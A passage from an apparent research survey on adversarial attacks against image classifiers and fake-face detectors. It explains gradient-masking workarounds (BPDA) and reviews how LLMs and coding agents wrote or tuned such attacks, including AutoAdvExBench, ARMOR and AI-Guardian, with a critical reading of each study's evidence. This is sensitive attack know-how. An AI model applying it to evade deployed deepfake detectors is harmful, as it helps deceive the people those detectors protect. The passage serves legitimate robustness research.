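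$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where $J_g$ contains the derivatives of the rounding step. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes what it rounds to, so these derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the whole gradient is zero too. The PGD update becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot 0\big) = x^{t}$$

for every step size $\alpha$. It makes no difference whether a schedule, a feedback rule or a language model chooses $\alpha$, because the picture never moves. Restarting from a random point doesn't help either, since the gradient is almost certainly zero there as well.

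Athalye and colleagues' remedy relies on $g(x)$ being close to $x$. The attack still sends the picture through the complete defence, rounding included, to get the classifier's answer. This is the forward pass. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attack treats $g$ as if it returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a component changes the picture more, the attacker needs a different smooth function that behaves like that component.

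Suppose a single pixel has the value 120, the budget is 8, and $f$ errs when it receives a value above 122. Because 120 rounds to itself, the classifier is correct at first. With the approximation, the gradient points upwards, and a step of 3 gives 123, which still rounds to 120, so the answer doesn't change. The next step gives 126, which rounds to 128, and the classifier errs. A step of 1 succeeds after five steps and a step of 8 after one, so the step size now determines only how fast the attack works.

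Deleting the rounding from both passes would have worked less well. An attack on $f$ alone would stop at 123, which fools $f$, but the defended classifier rounds it back to 120 and classifies the image correctly. Athalye and colleagues found in practice that replacing the troublesome component in both passes failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

Feedback can even make the attack fail here. Under the halving rule from the earlier toy example, the attack would return to 120 after its first step, because moving to 123 didn't raise the margin. It would then halve the step, try 121.5, and keep halving. No step shorter than 4 from 120 changes the rounded value, so the attack would never succeed, whereas a constant step of 3 succeeds on the second try.

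Some other defences block gradients by altering the picture at random. The gradient from one random draw is misleading, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws. Others run an optimisation loop on the picture before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through the loop. Against these, the attacker searches only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need the loop's gradient.

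With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less. A network with usable gradients, which Mądry's group had trained on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy. There is much less reason to redesign the attack for networks like this one, because they have no blocked gradient to repair. The RobustBench records suggest that better settings would gain little more on them either.

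The case is also weaker for attacks that transfer between models. ARMOR takes its gradients from surrogate models, so a defence that blocks the target's gradients doesn't stop it.

### L-AutoDA: a language model writes the attack beforehand

In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the formula that a label-only attack uses to generate its next attempt, and kept a numerical rule for the step size.

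Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write a short function that combines the original picture $x_0$, the current adversarial picture $x_1$, random noise $n$ and a step-size factor $s$ into a new candidate. A program tried each function on eight CIFAR-10 pictures, with at most 8,000 queries, and scored it by how close the altered pictures were to the originals. GPT-3.5 then combined pairs of functions or made small changes to single ones, for 20 generations of ten functions each.

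The winning function is

$$x = x_1 + s\Big(d + \frac{d}{m}\Big) + s\Big(n + s\,\frac{n}{m}\Big), \qquad d = x_0 - x_1, \quad m = \max(\|d\|_2, \|n\|_2).$$

It looks more elaborate than it is. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the noise has a length of about 55, and $m$ is at least about that large. Dividing by $m$ makes the second term in each bracket tiny, which leaves

$$x \approx x_1 + s\,(x_0 - x_1) + s\,n.$$

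GPT-3.5's attack moves a fraction $s$ of the way towards the original image and adds noise in proportion to $s$. This is close to Dong and colleagues' earlier Evolutionary attack, which also combines a pull towards the original with random noise.

This formula depends heavily on the step-size rule. The noise moves the picture by about $55s$, mostly sideways, so $s$ has to shrink as the attack approaches the original, or nearly every candidate will end up further away. Guo and colleagues left the setting of $s$ to AutoDA's step-size rule, so the language model plays no part in it while the attack is running.

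They tested the function on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against an ordinary ResNet-18, counting an attack as successful if the change to the image had an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. The table gives success rates by number of queries.

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

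L-AutoDA's changes were the smallest on average at all three points. At 5,000 queries they averaged 0.62, compared with 1.09 for the Boundary Attack, but almost none were yet below 0.5. They probably fell below 0.5 so late partly because the search scored each function only after the full 8,000 queries. An attacker who needed changes below 0.5 and could make only 5,000 queries would do better with the much older Boundary Attack.

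The comparison has two weaknesses. HopSkipJump came second of five attacks on CIFAR-100 in Duwe and colleagues' tests, so its poor result here may reflect unsuitable settings. Guo and colleagues also left out AutoDA, in which a computer searched for the formula without a language model. Including it would have been the best test of what GPT-3.5 contributed. They estimate that L-AutoDA takes one or two days to produce an attack, compared with one or two months for AutoDA's approach, which first requires experts to design a special programming language.

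### GPT-4 as programmer

L-AutoDA produced a general attack on an undefended network. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) used a language model to break a specific defence, AI-Guardian, which had appeared at a leading security conference that year. Its designers claimed it was 98% robust.

AI-Guardian depends on three secrets: a mask that marks some pixels for replacement, a pattern to put in their place, and a shuffled list of class labels. The network learns to give the normal label to a normal picture and the shuffled label to a picture with the pattern inserted. To classify a picture, the server inserts the pattern, runs the network and converts the shuffled label back to the normal one. An attacker has full access to the network and can query the server for scores, but doesn't know the secrets.

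Carlini's attack recovers the secrets one at a time:

1. To find the mask, it changes one pixel at a time in a blank picture. If the server's scores stay exactly the same, the server must be replacing that pixel. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 785 queries.
2. To find the label order, it tries to turn each class into every other class with a single change that works on many pictures, using only ten gradient steps. Training has made one conversion unusually easy for each class, and that conversion reveals the reshuffled label.
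3. To find the pattern, it uses gradient descent to look for one that reproduces the scores the server has already returned.

Carlini trained 100 networks with random secrets to test each stage, and every stage recovered its secret perfectly. The complete attack cut robustness to 8% on the official models. Tuning played almost no part. The only setting with a special role is the ten-step limit in the second stage, which keeps the attack weak so that only the easy conversions succeed. A controller rewarded for a higher success rate would have raised the limit and hidden the difference that the attack relies on.

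GPT-4 wrote the code for all of this, apart from small bugs that Carlini fixed by hand. The ideas were Carlini's, including bad ones such as trying to recover the pattern before the label order, and GPT-4 wrote working code for those too. Its replies never included clarifying questions, even when an instruction was unclear. Its routine code had almost no errors, and its mistakes were in the complicated algorithmic parts. Carlini had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster himself.

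He had also identified the weakness before GPT-4 was involved. AI-Guardian's designers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, even when allowed changes of twice the full range of pixel values. No classifier can withstand changes that large, so the low success rate was a sign that the attacks were broken. So in 2023 a language model could write the code for a defence-specific attack, but a person still had to find the defence's weakness.

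### AutoAdvExBench: agents without a human guide

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could design and write such attacks on their own. They narrowed about 600,000 research papers down to 211 varied defences with public code, and got 51 implementations, from 46 papers, to run. They added 24 exercises from a course on evaluating defences, each a clean rewrite of a published defence.

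An agent, a language model that can run code and read the results, receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures. It has to return altered versions of the pictures, with changes no larger than a fixed limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the task into the four steps that a human expert would follow. The agent first gets the defence to run as a function from pictures to scores, then makes that function differentiable, then tries the one-step attack FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and finally extends the attack to PGD. For each model, the table shows how many of the 51 real defences it got through each step.

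| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Every model failed on more defences at the first step, which involves no attack, than at any other. Many defences modify the picture in ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into operations on whole arrays of numbers. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but rejected it because the outputs didn't match exactly. No model broke any of the sixteen defences that used the first version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

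The agents were also weak at the later steps, which required the kind of insight that Athalye and colleagues had described. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case it wrote a stand-in gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for an attack. When PGD failed because of a blocked gradient, the model never found the right repair.

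Once the one-step attack worked, PGD usually worked too, in 11 of 13 cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits the view that attack settings are rarely the main obstacle, but the test for whether a defence is broken is too coarse to detect small gains from tuning them.

Carlini and colleagues also tested a design that resembles ARMOR's. After every five actions by an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second model, o3-mini, read the agent's history and suggested what to do next. The agent broke fewer defences with this advice than without it. On the real defences, at least, o3-mini was a weaker attacker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a better adviser might have helped.

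The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), gives much higher figures than the first version, from March 2025.

| Result | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first version reported results only for single agents, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real defences. The conference version added the newer Claude Opus 4 and combined the results of several agents. On real defences, the newer model accounts for nine points of the increase and combining results accounts for seven. The combined result presumably counts a defence as broken if any agent breaks it, so it reflects more attempts than a single agent's result. This is still a fair measure because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

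These results make the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate such attacks partly out of date, because agents broke more than a third of the real defences without human guidance on the particular defence. However, researchers had supplied the four-step procedure, and some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that seeing those attacks helped much, since giving an agent the earlier attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate.

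*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on security exercises that allow only queries to the target. On the tasks that involve fooling an image classifier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of its runs, o3-mini in 36.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 27.5%. GPT-4.5 reached 48.8%, but in only about half as many runs, so its lead over Claude is weak evidence that it is better. These rates are closer to those on AutoAdvExBench's exercises than to those on its real defences, as expected, since the AIRTBench tasks are also exercises with clean interfaces.

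All these scores date from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. The AutoAdvExBench project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. Models most often failed because they could not get unfamiliar research code to run, and language models were improving quickly at this kind of work. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year by the time Carlini and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper. It is harder to predict how much better current models are at repairing blocked gradients. *Claudini* reports that in 2026 agents also improved on existing algorithms for attacking language models, rather than image classifiers.

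## What caused ARMOR's higher success rate

The main evidence that a language model should adjust an attack's settings while the attack runs is a single comparison from January 2026, in which Lee and colleagues tested ARMOR alongside eleven other attacks. ARMOR fooled the target network about twice as often as the next-best attack. That lead is too large to be luck, but ARMOR also differed from the other attacks in ways unrelated to language models.

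### The comparison

The test pictures were 710 computer-generated faces from AADD-2025, a competition in fooling fake-face detectors. They belong to its low-quality set, whose pictures were shrunk and compressed to imitate those on social media. The surrogates were ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and an attack succeeded when ViT-B/16 labelled an altered fake as real. Lee and colleagues set a common budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture.

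The table gives the main results on ViT-B/16. The three FGSM attacks are standard transfer attacks. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient, and DI-FGSM computes it on randomly resized copies of the image.

| Attack | Pictures fooled (of 710) | Success rate | SSIM | SSIM-weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 281 | 0.396 | 0.701 | 0.280 |
| AutoAttack-PGD | 139 | 0.196 | 0.563 | 0.108 |
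| TI-FGSM | 107 | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.136 |
| MI-FGSM | 48 | 0.068 | 0.747 | 0.051 |
| DI-FGSM | 27 | 0.038 | 0.848 | 0.032 |
| Square Attack | 6 | 0.008 | 0.884 | 0.008 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.003 | 0.973 | 0.003 |

Lee and colleagues print ARMOR's success rate as 0.396 ± 0.489, which looks like an enormous margin of error. It is actually the spread across pictures. Each picture counts as 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the standard deviation of such a list depends only on the success rate:

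$$\sqrt{0.396 \times (1-0.396)} = 0.489.$$

The uncertainty of the rate itself shrinks with the number of pictures. An approximate 95% interval is

$$0.396 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.489}{\sqrt{710}} = 0.396 \pm 0.036.$$

The same calculation for AutoAttack-PGD gives 0.196 ± 0.029. The two intervals are far apart, so the random choice of pictures doesn't explain the gap.

ARMOR also led in other tests that Korgialas and colleagues published in July. It fooled Swin-B, another transformer, on 37.1% of the low-quality pictures, compared with 18.3% for AutoAttack-PGD. ARMOR fooled ViT-B/16 on 28.3% of the competition's high-quality pictures, and AutoAttack-PGD did so on 14.9%. On 200 fakes from a different collection, the success rates were 27.0% for ARMOR and 13.5% for AutoAttack-PGD. No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment.

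Lee and colleagues report that ARMOR fooled both surrogates on every picture, with an SSIM of about 0.98, but those altered pictures aren't the ones that fooled ViT-B/16. When ARMOR has full access to a detector, it returns whichever attack or blend scores best on confidence and SSIM. For a hidden target, it returns the blend, which is much more distorted. The table therefore doesn't show that one nearly unchanged picture can fool all three detectors.

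### A larger budget and more visible changes

ARMOR may not have kept to the common budget of 8/255 throughout. Its conductor chooses the budget, and its stagnation rule can raise that budget, up to a maximum that Lee and colleagues don't report. For ARMOR++, the maximum is 16/255, while the ordinary attacks in the July comparison stayed at 8/255. If the original ARMOR had the same maximum, it could change pixels by up to twice the common limit on the pictures where it was failing.

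A larger budget seems to help on this task. In *MIG-COW*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) attacked all 1,403 of the competition's pictures with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, using the two surrogates the organisers supplied, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. MI-FGSM fooled the competition's ViT-B/16 on 3.4% of the pictures, with an SSIM of 0.91. In Lee and colleagues' table, the same attack succeeds twice as often, with an SSIM of 0.75. Their larger budget is probably part of the reason, though the sets of pictures also differ, and about half of Seo and colleagues' were of high quality.

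Results in ARMOR++ allow a rough estimate of how much escalation contributes. Removing the strategist, which raises the budget and lowers the SSIM floor, reduced the success rate from 44.3% to 37.4%, a drop of about seven points, compared with a 25-point lead over AutoAttack-PGD. The estimate may be too low, because the rules also allow the conductor to start above 8/255, and no variant holds both the conductor and the strategist to that limit. Still, a larger budget probably explains less than half of the lead.

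AutoAttack-PGD distorted the pictures more than ARMOR did, with an SSIM of 0.563 against 0.701, but fooled the target half as often. Greater distortion therefore can't explain why ARMOR beat it, and isn't enough on its own to make an attack transfer.

The comparison with TI-FGSM is much less secure. TI-FGSM's images had an SSIM of 0.907, so it could have distorted them much more before they looked as altered as ARMOR's. Weighting by SSIM leaves ARMOR ahead, at 0.280 against 0.136, but this only discounts the successes each attack had and doesn't account for how many more TI-FGSM would have had with a larger distortion budget. A fair test would raise that budget until the average SSIM fell to 0.70. TI-FGSM would then have to fool the classifier on 40% of the images to match ARMOR's weighted score.

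ARMOR's distortion also varies far more from picture to picture. The standard deviation of its SSIM is 0.170, compared with 0.037 for AutoAttack-PGD and 0.034 for TI-FGSM, so some of its successes must be considerably more distorted than its average SSIM of 0.701 suggests. Escalation on difficult pictures would produce this spread, but so would differences in the mix of attacks blended for each picture, and Lee and colleagues don't give the final budget for each picture.

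### Confidence scores from the target

ARMOR uses ViT-B/16's confidence in the label "real" to choose the blend, inform the advisor and detect stagnation, which could make its success rate much higher. If an attacker has five blends of a picture, each with an independent 10% chance of fooling the target, choosing one blindly succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who can see the target's response to each blend succeeds whenever at least one works, which is 41% of the time. Real blends of one picture are not independent, so the gain from five blends would be smaller, but ARMOR's mixer tries hundreds per round.

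The mixer's search is also easy because it sets only three weights. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that has the same advantage but doesn't use a language model. It adjusts each surrogate's weight according to the target's responses, whereas earlier attacks usually weighted all surrogates equally. Because there are so few weights to adjust, a numerical search can get useful information from each query.

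Korgialas and colleagues appear to have tested this explanation. They report that when they removed the target's confidence from ARMOR's mixing score, the success rate was again 0.396. Taken at face value, this result means the target's confidence contributed nothing to the blend.

This may not have been a new measurement. The target success rates of all twelve attacks are the same in January and July to three decimal places, although the July test used 713 pictures instead of 710 and nearly all the attacks that rely on surrogates had gained a third one, EfficientNet-B4. A new surrogate changes the gradients, which would probably make at least a few pictures switch from failure to success. Two of the rates, 0.068 and 0.061, correspond to 48 and 43 pictures out of 710, but to no whole number of pictures out of 713. The simplest explanation is that Korgialas and colleagues reused some of the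 January figures. If ARMOR's was among them, nobody has measured how well it performs without the target's confidence.

The better evidence comes from ARMOR++, which never queries its target and reached a 44.3% success rate. A version with only ARMOR's three attacks, but with the third surrogate, reached 39.6%. These results make it plausible that such a system can do well without seeing the target's responses, but they don't measure how much those responses helped the original ARMOR. Oddly, the three-attack version matches the original in both the average and spread of its SSIM, despite its extra surrogate.

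### The choice of competing attacks

ARMOR's twofold lead means less if the other attacks were badly set up, and the Square Attack results suggest that some were. In the January table, Square Attack never fools ResNet-50 in the row that names it alone, but AutoAttack's version of it fools ResNet-50 on 97.6% of the pictures. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reported 56.3% for Square Attack against a ResNet-50 detector on the whole competition set. The pictures overlap and the type of network is the same, so most of the difference must come from the attack's settings or from differences between the trained detectors, though a reader can't tell which.

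The query-based attacks had a more basic disadvantage. Korgialas and colleagues explain that, following the January paper, they let these attacks query only the surrogates and then tested the final images once on the target. This rule is reasonable for a pure transfer test, but it removes the target feedback that such attacks are designed to use, which ARMOR's January formulas kept. The success rates of 0.3% to 0.8% for these attacks are therefore weak evidence of what numerical feedback from the target can achieve.

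The reinforcement-learning attack, taken from Domico and colleagues, didn't fool either surrogate on any picture. In its original form, it changes only five values per step, and a face at ARMOR's resolution has 49 times as many values as the small pictures it was designed for. Korgialas and colleagues count about 1,500 evaluations per picture for this attack. At five values per evaluation, it could change at most 5% of the face. The attack probably failed more because the pictures were larger than because of any weakness in learned control.

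The transfer attacks are the most relevant competitors because ARMOR's central claim is about transfer. The four in the January table date from 2018 to 2020. More recent ones are much stronger, as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the benchmark's success rates on ViT, where TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM are called TIM and DIM.

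| Attack | How it tries to improve transfer | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 14.5% |
| TIM | smooths the gradient | 15.3% |
| DIM | randomly resizes and pads the picture | 27.5% |
| SSM | randomly changes the picture's frequencies | 50.7% |
| BSR | shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture | 54.3% |
| L2T | learns which transformations to combine | 63.2% |
| MEF | looks for regions where the loss is flat | 68.4% |
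| OPS | applies many random transformations and perturbations | 90.6% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with ARMOR's because the budget is twice ARMOR's nominal one, any wrong answer among 1,000 categories counts as a success, and an object classifier doesn't depend on the faint traces used by a fake-face detector. The ratios between attacks are more informative. BSR succeeds 3.7 times as often as MI-FGSM, and OPS 6.2 times as often. If the same ratios held on the fake faces, BSR would succeed on about 25% of them and OPS on about 42%, compared with ARMOR's 39.6%. Nobody has tested this, and the ratios could easily differ for detectors, but a recent attack without a language model might well close much of the gap between MI-FGSM and ARMOR.

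The older attacks behave differently on the faces. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DIM does almost twice as well as MI-FGSM on ViT, but in the January table DI-FGSM does little more than half as well as MI-FGSM. Perhaps resizing works better on objects than on compressed faces, or perhaps the settings were poor. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) somewhat supports the second explanation. In its experiments on detectors of generated images, PGD transferred poorly, but attacking several detectors at once worked much better, especially with diverse inputs.

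ARMOR++ includes BSR and SSM (under the name SSA) among its five attacks. Korgialas and colleagues report that removing either one from the full system lowers the success rate by about six points, but they don't report how well either attack does on its own. That comparison would have taken little extra work, since both attacks were already running inside ARMOR++.

On a single surrogate, the choice of method can change the transfer success rate on ViT by 50 points or more. Wang and colleagues' benchmark also includes attacks that adjust themselves using numerical feedback, but these gained very little on ViT. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts its step size and momentum, reached 15.1%, barely more than MI-FGSM. With four convolutional surrogates, a plain average of the networks reached 32.2%. AdaEA, which keeps adjusting the weight of each surrogate, reached 32.1%, and SMER, which sets the weights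 by reinforcement learning, reached 33.0%.

Adjusting the transformations looks more promising. L2T chooses a new combination at each step and beats BSR by nine points. A related attack, AITL, trains a network to predict the best combination for each picture, much as ARMOR's conductor chooses settings from a description. It reached 52.7%. OPS beats both by a wide margin using random perturbations, but the benchmark lets some of these attacks compute many more gradients per step than others.

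Wang and colleagues consider unfair comparison a widespread problem in research on transfer attacks. Several newer gradient attacks do worse in their benchmark than the older VMI-FGSM, and apparently had not beaten it under equal conditions when they were proposed. ARMOR's table also makes an unfair comparison.

### Removing parts of the system

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the cause with an ablation, in which they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives their results on ViT-B/16.

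| Version of ARMOR | Pictures fooled (of 710) | Success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 281 | 0.396 | 0.701 |
| Equal weights for the three attacks | 7 | 0.010 | 0.959 |
| No image analysis | 4 | 0.006 | 0.810 |
| No image analysis and no conductor | 5 | 0.007 | 0.803 |

The ARMOR paper concludes that reasoning about the picture and coordination between the attacks are both essential. It also concludes that unguided adaptation can make transfer worse, because the version without image analysis did slightly worse than the version that also lacked the conductor. That conclusion depends on one picture out of 710.

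The drops are suspiciously large. MI-FGSM, a 2018 attack that takes only a few lines of code, fooled the detector on 48 pictures, while the reduced versions of ARMOR fooled it on between four and seven. In July, Korgialas and colleagues reported that ViT-B/16 was 98.59% accurate on unaltered low-quality pictures, which means about ten mistakes before any attack. If the January detector was similar, the reduced versions had no measurable effect. Their failure makes the complete system look good by comparison, but a competent tester without a language model would have noticed that the attack wasn't working and changed the defaults.

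Another problem is that equal weighting makes the change fainter. If the Carlini–Wagner attack raises a pixel value by 8 and the other two attacks leave it alone, the average raises it by only 2.7. These pictures were hardly altered, with an SSIM of 0.959, so the experiment compares a faint perturbation with a strong one as much as it compares two ways of choosing weights. Multiplying the averaged change by a constant until the SSIM fell to 0.70 would have separated the two effects.

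None of these versions removes only the advisor, the one part in which a language model responds to feedback. The July ablation of ARMOR++ includes a version that does, and the reduced versions in that ablation are more believable.

| Part removed from ARMOR++ | Success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.691 |
| Strategist (threshold rule) | 0.374 | 0.703 |
| Conductor (language model) | 0.311 | 0.700 |
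| Advisor (language model) | 0.287 | 0.706 |
| Image analysis (vision-language model) | 0.218 | 0.695 |
| Mixer (random hill climbing) | 0.104 | 0.919 |
| All of these | 0.012 | 0.945 |

Removing image analysis halves ARMOR++'s success rate, whereas it eliminated almost all of the January version's. ARMOR++ has more attacks and another surrogate, so it may be less fragile, but it is hard to credit image analysis with the January result when its importance changes this much between versions. The drops from removing each part also can't be read as shares of the success rate, because they add up to 92 points, more than twice the 44 points that the full system achieved. The parts must therefore depend heavily on one another.

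Removing the mixer, a numerical search, causes the largest drop in success rate. Korgialas and colleagues caution that this version also ran with fixed default settings, so it lost the language models' tuning too. A better comparison is with the version that has a mixer but no advisor, which reached 28.7%, against 10.4% for the version without a mixer. This suggests that the mixer added up to 18 points, but probably less, because equal weighting again made the change fainter.

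Of the language models, removing the one that analyzes the image lowered the success rate most. It runs only once, before the attack has produced any results, so if the figure is right, analyzing the image helped more than responding to feedback. The drop is surprisingly large, though, because only two of the five attacks, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA, include the map of promising regions in their formulas. Some of the effect may come through the conductor, which uses the same analysis to choose the starting settings.

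Removing the advisor lowered ARMOR's success rate by 15.6 percentage points, which is the only direct measurement of what a language model adds by changing an image attack's settings between runs. The 95% interval without the advisor, 25.6% to 32.1%, lies well below the full system's, 40.7% to 48.0%. Korgialas and colleagues describe their success rates as exact shares of 713 pictures, but five of the eleven rates in the ablation don't match any whole number of pictures. For example, 0.287 falls between 204 pictures, which would round to 0.286, and 205, which would round to 0.288. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such figures, and the discrepancies are far too small to affect the comparison.

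The harder problem is that the advisor was compared with settings that don't change in response to the results. With the advisor, the five attacks run with new settings in each round, which gives the final selection more varied candidates. Random changes to the settings would also do this, and a numerical optimiser or a list of five good configurations written in advance might too. Korgialas and colleagues tried none of these, and they acknowledge that they didn't search the possible fixed mixtures exhaustively.

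The missing experiment would keep the image analysis, the mixer, the strategist and the final selection, and replace only the advisor's proposals with random ones from the same allowed ranges. If the success rate fell back towards 29%, the language model's choices would explain the gain. If it stayed near 44%, variety alone would be enough to explain it. Korgialas and colleagues plan to release their code, prompts and per-image predictions, which would let others run this experiment.

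## Whether language models tune better than classical optimisers

Nobody has compared a language model with an ordinary optimiser at adjusting the settings of an image attack, and ARMOR's own tests don't include that comparison. The closest evidence comes from training machine-learning models, where someone also has to choose settings such as the step size and number of steps, see the result and choose again. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026, but their results conflict, largely because they allowed different numbers of trials and tested different language models.

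### Three optimisers

Random search draws each set of settings at random from the allowed ranges and keeps the best. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new settings, so any method that does should beat it.

TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, splits the trials so far into a good group and the rest. For a value $\varphi$ of some setting, it estimates how common that value is in the good group, $\ell(\varphi)$, and in the rest, $g(\varphi)$. It then tries values for which $\ell(\varphi)/g(\varphi)$ is high. If the good trials all had step sizes near 0.01 and step sizes in the rest varied widely, TPE tries more values near 0.01.

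CMA-ES, a kind of evolution strategy, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution,

$$\varphi \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C).$$

The mean $\mu$ is CMA-ES's current best guess at the settings, and the step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the candidates spread around it. The matrix $C$ describes which settings should change together. After each batch, CMA-ES moves $\mu$ towards the better candidates and updates $\sigma$ and $C$. If runs improve only when two settings rise together, the distribution of candidates stretches in that direction.

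Both TPE and CMA-ES need some results before they can adapt their search. In Optuna, a popular tuning program, TPE by default chooses settings at random for its first ten trials, and CMA-ES can't update its distribution until it has scored a whole batch.

### Hundreds of trials

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on *autoresearch*, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which a language model tries to improve the training of a much smaller one. Each trial trained the small model, which had about 50 million parameters, for five minutes. Each method had 24 hours of training time, enough for roughly 300 or more trials, and ran three times with different random seeds.

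Most methods could change the same 14 settings, including the network's depth, its batch size and several learning rates. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
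| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | all the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | all the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Qwen3.5-27B did worse than random search when it had to propose values for the 14 settings. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models of this size have trouble keeping track of a search, and their main evidence is the crash rates in the last column. A trial runs out of memory and crashes when settings such as depth and batch size are too large, so a method that learns from its history should soon stop crashing. TPE and CMA-ES mostly did. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well untried settings will work, had a record of all its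 earlier crashes and still ran out of memory in almost half its trials. A second version of LLAMBO crashed in 61% of trials, but it hides failed trials from the model, so its crash rate is poor evidence about whether the model can keep track of a search.

The plain Qwen model's problem, in the table's last row, looks more like too little exploration than losing track of the search. Its proposals hardly changed, so it almost never crashed. The average distance between consecutive proposals was a tenth of CMA-ES's, and after nearly 300 trials it had barely improved on the starting settings.

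These results don't rule out that a stronger model would do better. Ferreira and colleagues ran Qwen with reasoning switched off, and they don't report Opus 4.6 proposing values for the 14 settings on its own. When Opus could edit the code, it finished 0.0002 behind TPE, which is effectively a tie because results varied far more than that between seeds. But ARMOR's advisor is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it is closer to the model that did badly here than to Opus.

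### Centaur: a language model inside CMA-ES

In Centaur, which got the best score, CMA-ES runs the search and passes its proposal to a language model on about 30% of trials. The language model also receives the five best configurations so far, the last 20 results, and CMA-ES's current $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $C$, so it doesn't have to work out the state of the search from old trials. It can replace the proposal with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates on the result, whichever of them chose the settings.

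In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and a setting that let every layer of the network attend to long stretches of earlier text. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two, which suit graphics processors, and chose a short-range setting that uses less memory. The result was the best so far in that run. CMA-ES could find the advantage of powers of two only by happening to try them.

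The overall contribution of such knowledge is less clear. In the same run, the language model made 32% of the proposals and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than those of CMA-ES. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, consulted on only 10% of trials, brought the score to 0.9744, almost as good as Opus consulted on 30%. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, close to that model's score alone. These variants ran on only two seeds each.

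Occasional suggestions from a language model seem to help CMA-ES, perhaps by moving it out of a poor region when a run has started badly. Random jumps might do that too, but Ferreira and colleagues don't report a version that uses them in place of the language model. ARMOR's ablation has the same gap.

### A handful of trials

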